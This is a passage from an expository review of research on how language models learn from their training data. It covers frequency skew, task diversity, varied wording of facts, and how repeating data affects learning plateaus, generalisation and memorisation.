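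During the plateau, the model was learning to look facts up. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", it has to combine the parts of the name, retrieve what it has stored about that person and pass on the birthplace. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, does the combining and the passing on. Until those connections form, errors in the predicted birthplace mostly adjust how the model processes the wrong words. Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model from scratch with attention patterns copied from another model. The plateau disappeared when the patterns came from a model that had already passed it. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than untrained ones did, probably because the early model attended to words like "native" and neglected the name.

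The look-up procedure is the same for everyone, so a model can learn it from a few people who appear often in the data. In runs of 16,000 steps, the plateau was shortest when the exponent s was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Steeper skew lengthened it again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people. After the plateau, skew hindered learning because the model still had to learn each person separately, and the rare ones appeared too infrequently. The best exponent for final recall was therefore higher when there were more people or fewer training steps, since the plateau then took up more of the run.

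Training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally can avoid much of this trade-off. When the researchers used this schedule with 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the model reached 95% accuracy. To check whether ignoring some people throughout would have worked as well, they trained a model on only 83,000 people. It learned 98% of their details, which amounts to 63% for the full population. Starting with a subset had evidently helped the first model learn about the rest.

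### When skew slows learning down

The comparison of France and Brazil gives the opposite result. Chan and colleagues trained 163-million-parameter models on about a billion tokens of natural text, which each model saw twice. Models of this size did not learn the task from natural text, so they added sentences that named two countries and stated which had the larger area.

They then used a simple regression to work out how the model was choosing at each stage of training. It predicted the model's choice from the two countries' mention counts, positions in the question and areas. They removed one of these factors at a time and checked how much worse the predictions became. If removing the mention counts worsened the predictions most, they classed the model as relying on frequency.

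Three phases appeared. Early on, the model tended to choose the country it had seen more often, which here means France. Next it favoured either the first or the last country named, so swapping the order of France and Brazil changed its answer. In the last phase its choices followed the areas, and it chose Brazil. Whether it reached that phase depended on the amount of task data:

| Task sentences as a share of training data | Task tokens per pass | Course of learning |
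|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Frequency, then position, and no further |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | Frequency, then position, and no further |
| 0.1% | 1 million | Frequency, then position, then area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 10 million | Frequency, then area within the first 1,000 steps |

This resembles the threshold that Gu and colleagues found for biographies. In a further run with 1% task data, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the task sentences. Area predicted the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the others, so the model was not merely storing answers to particular pairs. But it may have learned a ranking of countries rather than their actual areas.

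Chan and colleagues tested the effect of skew by making country frequencies uniform in the natural text, the task sentences or both, while keeping the task data at 0.1%. The most common country had 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest when both kinds of text were Zipfian, and 11 times as many when both were uniform. The early preference for common countries was strong whenever the natural text was Zipfian and almost vanished when both were uniform. Area influenced the model's choices earliest and most strongly when both were uniform, and most weakly when both were Zipfian. Comparisons of countries' GDP showed the same pattern.

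Even late in training on Zipfian data, the model was more accurate when the right answer was the more common country. To even out how often countries appeared in the natural text, however, the researchers had to choose different documents. A corpus with as much about Madagascar as about the United States also covers different topics, which may explain some of the improvement.

The phases also appeared in OLMo-2 models, which had trained on trillions of tokens without any added task sentences. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models kept relying on position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. The largest model reached 85% accuracy by the end of pretraining, compared with 50% for guessing. These results show that the phases occur in the same order in larger models. But nobody retrained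 those models on flatter data, so the results are not evidence that it would have helped them.

### The theoretical case for a flatter mix

In theory, flattening the distribution also helps when the items have nothing in common. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history, with both subjects equally hard. A student has 100 hours to study. Suppose the error in each subject is one divided by the hours spent on it. Splitting the time 90 to 10 gives an expected error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2%. Splitting it 75 to 25 gives 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%, which is the lowest possible.

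In general, suppose the error on an item falls as n^(−a) after n examples, and the item makes up a share p of the test. The best training share q is the one at which an extra example would reduce the total error equally for every item. The reduction for one item is proportional to p × q^(−(a+1)), and setting this equal across items gives

q ∝ p^(1/(a+1)).

The best training mix is therefore flatter than the test distribution, unless the test distribution is uniform, in which case the best mix is uniform too. If the test distribution is Zipfian with exponent s = 1, and a = 1, the best training exponent is 0.5.

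A flatter mix can still leave out the rarest items. In the same paper, the optimal mix does so when a model learns an item from a single example and the budget is too small to cover them all. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer facts than its capacity allows, and that skewed frequencies make the shortfall worse. As a remedy, it similarly proposes selecting data to limit the number of facts and flatten their frequencies.

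### Which explanations fit the evidence?

The choice of test cases cannot explain the disagreement. Wang et al., Zucchet et al. and Chan et al. all gave common and rare items equal weight in their main tests, and two of the three groups still found that skewed training could help. Test frequencies matter to developers because people ask about France more often than about Tuvalu. For separate facts, the formula from Medvedev et al. then implies that the training data should contain more text about France than about Tuvalu, but that the gap should be smaller than the gap in how often people ask about them.

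Training length partly explains whether skewed data help or hinder learning. In the biography experiments, which tested this directly, less skew was better in longer runs. Similarly, in the state-tracking experiments, the steepest distribution led at first but fell behind later. But training length does not explain why, among the country models, those trained on uniform data were the first to use area. If it were the whole explanation, the models trained on skewed data should have had the faster start.

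The evidence does not support a simple rule that skew helps with composition and hurts otherwise. Skew shortened the plateau in recalling biographies, which takes no composition of facts. It hurt in comparing two countries, which does involve composition because the model has to combine two areas without writing them down.

The number of hidden steps may matter more. In the simplified task, the lower bound for uniform data is only about d examples when each example combines two skills, but d⁴ when it combines eight. A two-country comparison might therefore have too few steps for skew to help much, though this is conjecture, since comparing areas is a different operation from multiplying signs. Skewed data also sped up learning on the word problems in *The Power of Power Law*, even though these came with worked solutions. Written-out steps might be expected to remove the advantage of skew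 by letting the model learn each step separately, and Medvedev and colleagues did find that their theory for separate items predicted results well on a multi-step task with written steps.

Frequency may also offer a shortcut in one task but not in the others. Larger countries tend to have more mentions (the correlation between mentions and area is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model that always picks the country with more mentions will often be right, though it would be wrong about France and Brazil. In the arithmetic task, the ranks were random, so a number's frequency gave no clue to the answer.

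Some of the results count against this explanation, at least in its simplest form. Chan and colleagues also asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to choose the smaller, older or otherwise lesser of two things, in tasks where the more common name is usually wrong. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was still the best predictor of its choices in eight of nine such tasks. The model apparently favoured common names because they were common, whether or not they were correct. In the small models, the frequency phase was just as strong with 1% task data as with 0.1%, but the models with 1% soon learned to use area. An early preference for "France" therefore does not prevent a model from learning the task. It may delay learning when task data are scarce, but showing this would take an experiment with invented countries whose areas were unrelated to their frequencies.

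A simpler difference between the experiments is how often the models saw the rarest items. In the country experiments, the least common country had 26 mentions in the Zipfian natural text, while almost every country had about 10,000 in the flattened text. In the state-tracking experiment, the rarest permutation appeared roughly 64,000 times even with s = 1.5. Skew may do little harm when the rare items are still plentiful, and more harm when it leaves too few examples to learn from. The biographies fit this pattern only in part. Skew did the most harm once the model had to learn rare individuals. But when Zucchet and colleagues reduced the average number of sightings per person, by adding people or shortening training, the best skew exponent went up, because the model spent more of the run on the plateau. The country study compared skewed and uniform text at only one amount of data, so it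 did not test whether too few mentions of rare countries explain its result.

Developers have no single exponent to aim for, because values of 0.6 to 0.8 gave the shortest plateau for biographies but 0.75 was too flat for state tracking. Chan and colleagues suggest that flattening pretraining corpora could make learning more efficient, while Wang and colleagues propose reweighting data towards a power law or generating synthetic data that follow one. Neither group changed the training distribution of a model with more than 600 million parameters. Starting with skewed data and flattening them later would fit both sets of results, and the two-stage biography schedule used a similar approach. It is unknown whether this would also work for reasoning, or in a large corpus where thousands of skills reach their plateaus at different times.

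## How varied must examples be for a model to learn the rule?

The experiments on skew changed how often each item appeared but kept the set of items the same. A developer can also change how many different items there are. A thousand practice questions could cover ten kinds of problem with a hundred examples of each, a hundred kinds with ten examples of each, or a single sum in a thousand wordings. More diversity can therefore mean more tasks, more examples per task or more wordings, and each affects what a model learns in a different way.

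### From stored tasks to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks in a setting simple enough to compare a transformer with the best possible predictors. The setting is linear regression, which means estimating how a quantity y depends on some inputs x. Each x is a list of eight random numbers, and

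y = w·x + noise.

Here w is a list of eight hidden weights, and each value of w is one task. The product w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of x and y that share the same w, and the transformer predicts each y from the pairs before it.

Before training, the researchers drew M values of w at random. Every training sequence used one of these values with new inputs and new noise, so the model never trained on the same sequence twice. The researchers then tested the model on new values of w.

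The lowest possible training loss comes from a predictor that relies on a list of the M training tasks. It measures how badly each task fits the pairs in the prompt, Eᵢ = Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)², and takes an average of the tasks that gives more weight to those that fit well:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²).

For new tasks, the best predictor is *ridge regression*:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

X is a table with one row for each x in the prompt, y is the list of matching values, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression fits the pairs in the prompt while keeping the weights small. The formula doesn't use the training tasks, so it works for any w.

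The two predictors can give very different estimates. Suppose x is a single number and the training data contain only two tasks, w = 2 and w = −1. A prompt from a new task, w = 0.8, begins with x = 1 and y = 0.8. The memorising predictor estimates w as 1.92, because 2 fits this pair better than −1 does, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.64. After ten such pairs, the ridge regression estimate is 0.78 and the memorising predictor's is 2.

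The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 tasks, it matched the memorising predictor, so it did as well as possible on the training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved gradually towards ridge regression. To see where longer training would lead, the researchers doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. Up to about 2^14 (16,384) tasks, the extra sequences moved the model towards the memorising predictor and made it worse on new tasks. From 2^15 (32,768) tasks, they moved it towards ridge regression, even on the training tasks.

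That second result is odd because ridge regression is not the best predictor for the training data. Every training sequence comes from one of the M tasks, so the memorising predictor has lower training loss at any M. Above the threshold, the transformer solves new tasks only because it does not fully match its training distribution.

One possible reason is that the transformer cannot store so many tasks precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the memorising predictor, replacing each stored task with a cloud of similar tasks. Even with the best amount of blur, the blurred predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer. They suggest instead that training favours simpler solutions. As support, they found that the threshold fell when they increased *weight decay*, a setting that steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training, although the resulting models were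 also less accurate.

The threshold is low compared with the range of possible tasks. Raising the number of inputs from 8 to 32 increased the threshold only about fourfold, to roughly 2^16, while the number of tasks needed to cover the whole range grows exponentially. Later theory gives a similar result. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), a model with ten inputs gets worse on new tasks as it trains on 10 tasks, but steadily improves as it trains on 100.

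The task count M is only a rough measure of diversity, however. A million tasks whose values of w all lie in one plane cover only two of the eight directions in which w can vary. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that contain the tasks. With enough diversity in this sense, a model can solve tasks that have zero probability under the training distribution. The paper proves this for a simplified model and confirms it in experiments with GPT-2.

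### A race between two circuits

Raventós and colleagues located a threshold but did not identify what changes inside the model. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) identified what changes in two-layer transformers trained on a different task. They trained the models to predict the next state in sequences generated by K *Markov chains*, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for moving among ten states.

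A model can predict the next state by working out which of the K chains produced the sequence and using a stored copy of that chain's transition table. This needs only a short stretch of the sequence, but fails on new chains. A model can also ignore the stored chains and count what followed the current state earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. If the current state is B and the earlier Bs were followed by D, A and D, the model gives D a probability of about two thirds.

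Models trained on more than about 94 chains developed a counting circuit called an *induction head*. Its first attention layer copies into each position the state just before it. The second layer finds the positions whose copied state matches the current state and averages the states at those positions. Models trained on fewer chains developed a circuit that averages information about all pairs of neighbouring states into one vector, which identifies the chain. Replacing this vector with one from another chain's sequence made the model's predictions follow that other chain's table.

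Gibson and colleagues call this transition *kinetic* because it depends on which circuit forms first rather than which would eventually predict better. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Both circuits contribute to the model's predictions, and training strengthens whichever is already more accurate. The other then receives smaller updates, so an early lead grows.

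To test this explanation, the researchers separately changed how quickly the model learned each circuit. Slowing down the learning of the induction head about doubled the critical number of chains, with the same data and architecture. Speeding up memorisation, by telling the model which chain each sequence came from, raised the critical number about tenfold. Chance also matters, since in 64 training runs with 94 chains, differing only in their random starting points, some models developed the induction head early and others never did. The critical diversity therefore cannot be worked out from the data alone, because it depends on the whole training process, including the optimiser's settings.

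An induction head that forms before the model memorises its training data can still be displaced later. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, the models learned to generalise, then slowly memorised the training chains and got worse on new ones. Whether the data appear to teach the rule therefore depends on when a researcher tests the model. Above about 7,000 chains, Gibson and colleagues expect a model to keep generalising because it cannot store all the tables. They estimated this threshold from how the delay before memorisation grew with the number of chains, since no training run is long enough to show that a model will never memorise.

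The regression threshold probably corresponds to this upper limit. Below the threshold, the small regression models also approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. Making the models wider or deeper raised the threshold, as expected if storage set the limit.

### Grokking and coverage

The same competition can occur within a single task. A network *groks* when it generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Researchers usually study this in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so a researcher can train a network on a chosen fraction of them, called the coverage of the training data, and test it on the rest.

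Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how coverage affects the time a network takes to generalise. The study used networks with 100,000 to 960,000 parameters, which had no attention layers, and trained them on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. They trained on 30% to 97% of the cases. For the 297 runs that generalised, with the other training settings held fixed, the number of steps until test accuracy passed 95% was roughly

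T ∝ (data fraction)^(−2.04) × (width)^(−0.27),

where width is the number of units in a layer. Doubling the data fraction made the networks generalise about four times sooner, while doubling the width made them only 1.2 times faster. The exponent for the data fraction was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12). The formula, which also includes the learning rate and weight decay, explains 73% of the variation in log T. It is less certain for width, because Kataria tried only three widths. It also leaves out the 59 runs that never generalised. Many of these had low weight decay, so a network may need more than good coverage.

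In this study, a larger fraction of the cases also meant more cases. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, kept the fraction at one half and changed the modulus, so that the number of cases grew while coverage stayed the same. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division. They also measured how long each model took to memorise the same amount of random data, which has no rule to learn. Memorisation time was about

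12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data,

where f is the share of the model's storage capacity that the data would fill. A model takes about 37 passes if the data would fill a tenth of its capacity, and over 1,000 if they would fill four tenths.

Large models therefore memorised quickly and then grokked. Smaller ones often learned the rule without memorising first, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. Song and Ye predicted from their results for moduli up to 139 that no model would grok consistently above about 168, because learning the rule would be faster than memorising at every size. As predicted, no model size grokked in all ten runs at 197 or 199. Half of the cases modulo 199 is 19,701 examples, compared with 6,328 modulo 113. So the number of examples matters even when coverage stays the same, because a longer list of answers takes longer to memorise.

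More examples do not always speed up learning, though. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), Shin So, Kyelim Lee and Albert No trained small transformers to fill in the score table of a standard method for aligning DNA sequences. The models needed the fewest training steps to reach high accuracy with a medium-sized dataset, and needed more steps with larger ones. In three-digit multiplication, by contrast, more data sped up learning until adding more stopped making a difference.

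The researchers traced part of the slowdown to chance patterns in small samples. They used a rule in which a cell becomes 1 if its two neighbours differ and 0 if they match. In perfectly balanced data, neither neighbour alone helps predict the result, so a model has to learn the whole rule at once. A small sample is slightly unbalanced by chance, so a single neighbour can partly predict the result, and the model can start learning from that. When the researchers unbalanced the training data on purpose, models generalised faster on balanced tests. Skewed data had a similar advantage in state tracking, where a few common items helped the model to start learning. Chance imbalance may be one reason why repeating a small set of examples can speed up learning.

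### One fact in many wordings

A fact about one person can't be derived from a rule, so a model has to memorise it. The model can store the fact in a form that only lets it complete a familiar sentence, or in one that also lets it answer new questions. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found that the form depends on how many ways the training text states the fact.

Researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering details such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked it the same questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in the biographies.

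| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five per person in different wordings, same order | 41% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| One wording per person, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five per person in different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly, since it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. A model with 682 million parameters did no better on the questions, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

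To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When every person had one biography in a fixed order, a classifier could not read the employer until just before it appeared in the text. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the earlier details, such as "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question contains only the name, which was not enough to retrieve the employer. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the details before the employer varied, and only the name reliably predicted it. The classifiers could then read nearly every detail before any of them appeared in the biography.

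Adding questions to the pretraining data had a similar effect. When the researchers included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person still had only one biography. Questions link a detail directly to a name, so training on them leads the model to store the detail with the name.

Storing a detail under a person's name does not let a model recover the name from the detail. In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that models almost never identify a person from the details, even when they have stored the facts perfectly.

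Varied wording also helps when developers add facts to a trained model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the models either on a single statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences. They then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted answers that only stated the fact.

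Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, so they could often state a fact without being able to use it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have given these models an unfair advantage. But the gap was still just 5.4 points when training used only 24 different requests to recall or restate the fact. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the models' use of the facts.

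The difference was larger after the 4-billion-parameter model had learned twenty facts one after another. It correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen when it had learned every fact from varied examples, and 1% when it had learned every fact from a repeated statement. A further experiment showed that this gap depended on how the model learned the later facts. After ten later facts, its accuracy on an earlier fact was 44 to 48% if the later ones came with varied examples and 8 to 9% if they came as repeated statements, regardless of how it had learned the earlier fact. Training on varied examples therefore does less damage to what the model already knows, but does little to protect the new facts from later training. Variety itself may not be the cause, because repeated statements also changed the model's parameters more.

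The evidence on uniform wording across a whole corpus is weak. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 600 million parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens. For one of them, another model had rewritten the first half of the training text in common words and standard sentence forms. At the end of training, 77.2% of this model's weight matrices had statistics in a range often associated with good training, compared with 78.6% for a model trained on the original text. Zou and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage, but the difference is small and the measure describes the model's weights, not what it can do.

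### Can one kind of variety replace another?

With a fixed amount of training data, adding tasks leaves fewer examples of each. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) tests this trade-off with 1.2 million prompts. Going from 24 tasks to 192 cut the prompts per task from 50,000 to 6,250 but narrowed the gap between performance on training tasks and on new ones. A learner that could adapt its internal features mainly improved on new tasks, while one with fixed features improved on new tasks but got worse on those it had trained on.

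Extra examples of the same tasks cannot make up for having too few tasks. With 64 tasks, the regression model trained on about two million different sequences per task and still could not solve new tasks. More sequences helped only when there were enough tasks. By analogy, rewriting one algebra problem in a thousand ways should help a model recognise that problem, but may not help it solve others. None of these experiments tested this on word problems.

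Training on many facts does not make up for a lack of varied wording either. A model trained on one biography each of 100,000 people did not learn to answer questions about them. But varying the wording of some facts can help the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each still had only one biography. Adding ordinary text from books and Wikipedia did not have this effect. The look-up procedure that Zucchet and colleagues described may explain the difference. Training on the celebrities' biographies may have taught the model to store details under names, which it then did for everyone else.

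The Qwen3 models had presumably learned such a procedure in pretraining, but they still could not use many of the new facts after seeing each one repeated in a single wording. This is possibly because O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact separately, whereas the celebrity biographies were present throughout pretraining, which kept rewarding the model for storing details under names. If so, developers who add facts after pretraining should vary the wording of each one, or mix in varied text about other things.

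Developers cannot use any of the thresholds in these experiments as a target. Raventós and colleagues could count tasks because they had generated them, but they point out that it is unclear how to divide natural text into tasks. For example, a page of worked algebra could be counted as one task or twenty.

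## Does repeating data help or harm?

A developer with a fixed training budget has to trade variety against repetition. A run of a billion examples can use a billion different ones or go through 25 million forty times. On ordinary web text, a second pass helps almost as much as new data, but later passes help less and eventually do harm. In arithmetic and in fine-tuning on long worked solutions, however, models trained on many passes through a small dataset have done much better than models trained on fewer passes through a larger one.

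### Repeated text

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the text each model saw appeared only once, and the other 10% consisted of copies of a small subset. The number of copies that did the most harm depended on the size of the model. For a model with 800 million parameters, it was about 100 copies, each making up 0.1% of the data. That model did about as well as a normally trained model with half as many parameters.

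Repeating a larger subset fewer times did less damage, as did repeating a smaller subset many more times. The damage peaked roughly where the model began to predict the repeated text almost perfectly. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the subset at this peak is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it takes up much of the model's capacity.

Repeated data did the most harm to the models' ability to copy text. The researchers tested this with the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, repeated eleven times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens and was repeated the most harmful number of times, some models copied no better than normal models a third of their size, though their overall loss was no worse than that of a normal model about 15% smaller. The induction heads, which do the copying, were also weaker.

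Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found much milder effects when they repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part of it. They trained over 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. The largest had only 0.5% higher loss after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion. They fitted a formula in which one pass over U distinct tokens followed by r extra passes is worth as much as

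U × [1 + 15(1 − e^(−r/15))]

new tokens. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original data, sixteen are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

The formula allows repeated data to become worthless but not harmful, although loss rose partway through some of the most repetitive runs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the predicted loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to

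z = r × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, so repetition costs more when a model is large for its data. They fitted the penalty to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, then compared the advice that the two approaches gave. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the older formula recommended seven passes with a 950-million-parameter model. A fuller version of the new one recommended three passes with 2.2 billion parameters, and this model predicted held-out text better. Weight decay at ten times the standard strength cut the penalty by about 70%.

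How many times data can usefully be repeated depends on the size of the dataset and the model. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, proved for linear regression that the useful number of passes grows with the dataset, and found the same pattern in a 300-million-parameter language model trained on 0.2 to 2 billion distinct tokens. But larger models tolerate fewer passes over the same data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

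Chai and Xiong found that, in models with 23 to 361 million parameters, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. With the same total number of repeats, loss was higher when the model saw each chunk of data several times in succession, or when the repeats were concentrated in fewer documents. The result for fewer documents is consistent with the severe damage that Hernandez and colleagues found when a small subset of the data was repeated many times.

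### Why small trials mislead

Developers often choose a data mix by testing several in short training runs. A scarce, high-quality source is repeated fewer times in a short run than in a long one, so the short run does not show how much harm the extra repetition will do. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error with models of up to 1.17 billion parameters. They mixed web text with WikiText, a set of selected Wikipedia articles totalling 117 million tokens, and judged each mix by the model's loss on held-out WikiText.

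For the largest model, the best mix in a run of 3.74 billion tokens was 15% WikiText and 85% web text, which meant about five passes over WikiText. In a trial a sixteenth as long, the best mix was WikiText alone, repeated twice. Using that mix in the full run would have meant 32 passes.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source along with the short run. When the researchers used only a sixteenth of WikiText in the short run, each mix repeated it as many times as it would in the full run, and the predicted share of web text was off by 10 percentage points instead of 85. The method failed for a model with 30 million parameters, which did best with about 24 passes and for which a sixteenth of WikiText was too little to learn from.

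### Arithmetic that models learned only with repetition

In all of these experiments, new text was at least about as good as repeated text. In *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) found cases where new data was far worse. They trained models with 35 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million (for 12 and 18, it is 6), and counted how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 each model could recognise. After about a billion training examples, models that had seen nearly every example once recognised 27 divisors on average, while models that had seen 25 million examples 42 times each recognised 62.

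A dataset could also be too small, and the best size increased with the length of the training run. Models with 1 million distinct examples were among the best after 30 million training examples, but they soon overfitted and never learned more than 21 divisors. Models with 5 million distinct examples levelled off at about 38.

Repetition made a bigger difference in multiplication modulo 67. None of 30 models learned the task from 600 million examples used once each. When the researchers used 50 million examples twelve times each, 7 of 25 models learned it almost perfectly and another 15 got at least half the answers right. With 10 million or fewer distinct examples, none learned it.

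Charton and Kempe then repeated only part of the data. In the divisor task, a quarter of the training examples came from a random set of 50,000, each of which the model saw about 3,000 times, and the rest were new. These models recognised 67 divisors, compared with 25 for models trained only on new examples. Choosing the 50,000 for their difficulty or their answers brought little or no improvement. Replacing the set after every 10 to 100 repeats made no difference, so the benefit did not depend on particular examples. However, repeated and new examples had to be mixed within each small batch. When each batch contained only one kind, the models failed to learn.

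### More passes over fewer reasoning traces

Repetition can also help much larger models after pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions written by another model. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, each on one trace. The scores are averages over two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

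| Passes | Distinct traces | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17% | 8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 37% | 29% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 39% | 23% |
| 128 | 400 | 38% | 12% |

Olmo3-7B stopped improving once it had practically memorised the traces, predicting 98% or more of their tokens correctly. Qwen3-4B memorised them sooner and then got worse. Loss on held-out traces rose while accuracy on the benchmarks was still improving, so a developer who stopped training when that loss began to rise would have missed most of the gain. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit a single pass, so the settings did not favour repetition.

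Much of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass through the data, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts before reaching the length limit, and an unfinished attempt has no final answer to score. After 32 passes, it finished about 89%. The correctness of the training solutions seems to have mattered less. In a separate experiment with mathematics traces, models trained on traces that ended in a wrong answer usually did as well as models trained on correct ones, or slightly better. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had, but they leave the cause as an open question.

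### How repetition shortens the plateau

There are two theories of why repetition helps models trained from scratch. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks where only a few tokens in a long input matter. A model has to learn both which tokens to attend to and how to use them, and it makes little progress on either until it has made some on the other.

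Their simplest task shows how this produces a plateau. The input is a sequence of T tokens, each a list of d random numbers. The right answer depends only on the last token and equals that token multiplied by a fixed table of weights, which the model isn't given. The model takes a weighted average of all the tokens and multiplies it by its own table.

At first, attention is uniform. In a sequence of 512 tokens, only the last token matters, but it gets 1/512 of the attention and the rest of the average is noise, so the model's table improves very slowly. Attention doesn't improve at all yet, because attending to the last token doesn't reduce the error until the table is slightly right. Once it is, attention begins to shift to that token. This strengthens the signal for the table, and a better table in turn strengthens the signal for attention.

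Let w measure how well the model's table matches the true one, and let a be the relevant token's advantage in attention score over the others. Both start at zero. Early in training,

dw/dt = (1 + a) / (T√d) and da/dt = w / (T√d).

Each quantity speeds up the other's growth, so both grow exponentially on a time scale of T√d. The loss hardly changes while they are small, then falls sharply.

If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, it starts with B times as much attention. In simulations, the length of the plateau closely followed

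1.51 × T^0.99 × B^(−0.99) × d^0.49.

The predicted plateau length is nearly proportional to T/B, where B is the number of times the relevant token appears, and to the square root of d. For T = 512 and d = 64, the formula gives a plateau of about 5,570 units of training time when the token appears once and about half that, 2,810, when it appears twice. In small two-layer transformers, the exponent on B was −0.80, so doubling the repetitions shortened the plateau by about 43%.

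Repetition across training examples works differently. Suppose that the relevant token is the same in a share p of the examples. The model soon learns what to do with that token, which draws its attention to the right position, and it can then learn to handle the other tokens. In theory, this shortens the plateau by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), which is about 2.1 when d = 64 and p = 0.25. Frequent permutations in state tracking, and people who appeared often in imbalanced biographies, helped models learn about rare ones in a similar way.

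Zucchet and colleagues also trained transformers to look up a value that was paired with a given key earlier in the prompt. Repeating the key within the prompt made learning up to four times faster, and using some keys more often across prompts made it up to twice as fast, even when the models were tested without repetition. With too much repetition, the models learned to pick the most frequent value in the prompt instead of finding the right pair. This worked when the key appeared several times, but the models did worse on prompts where it appeared once.

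### An explanation that does not need attention

Repetition also speeds up learning in networks without attention. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied this with a parity task in *Less Data, Faster Training*. Each input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs. The answer is the product of six of the values, and the network has to work out which six.

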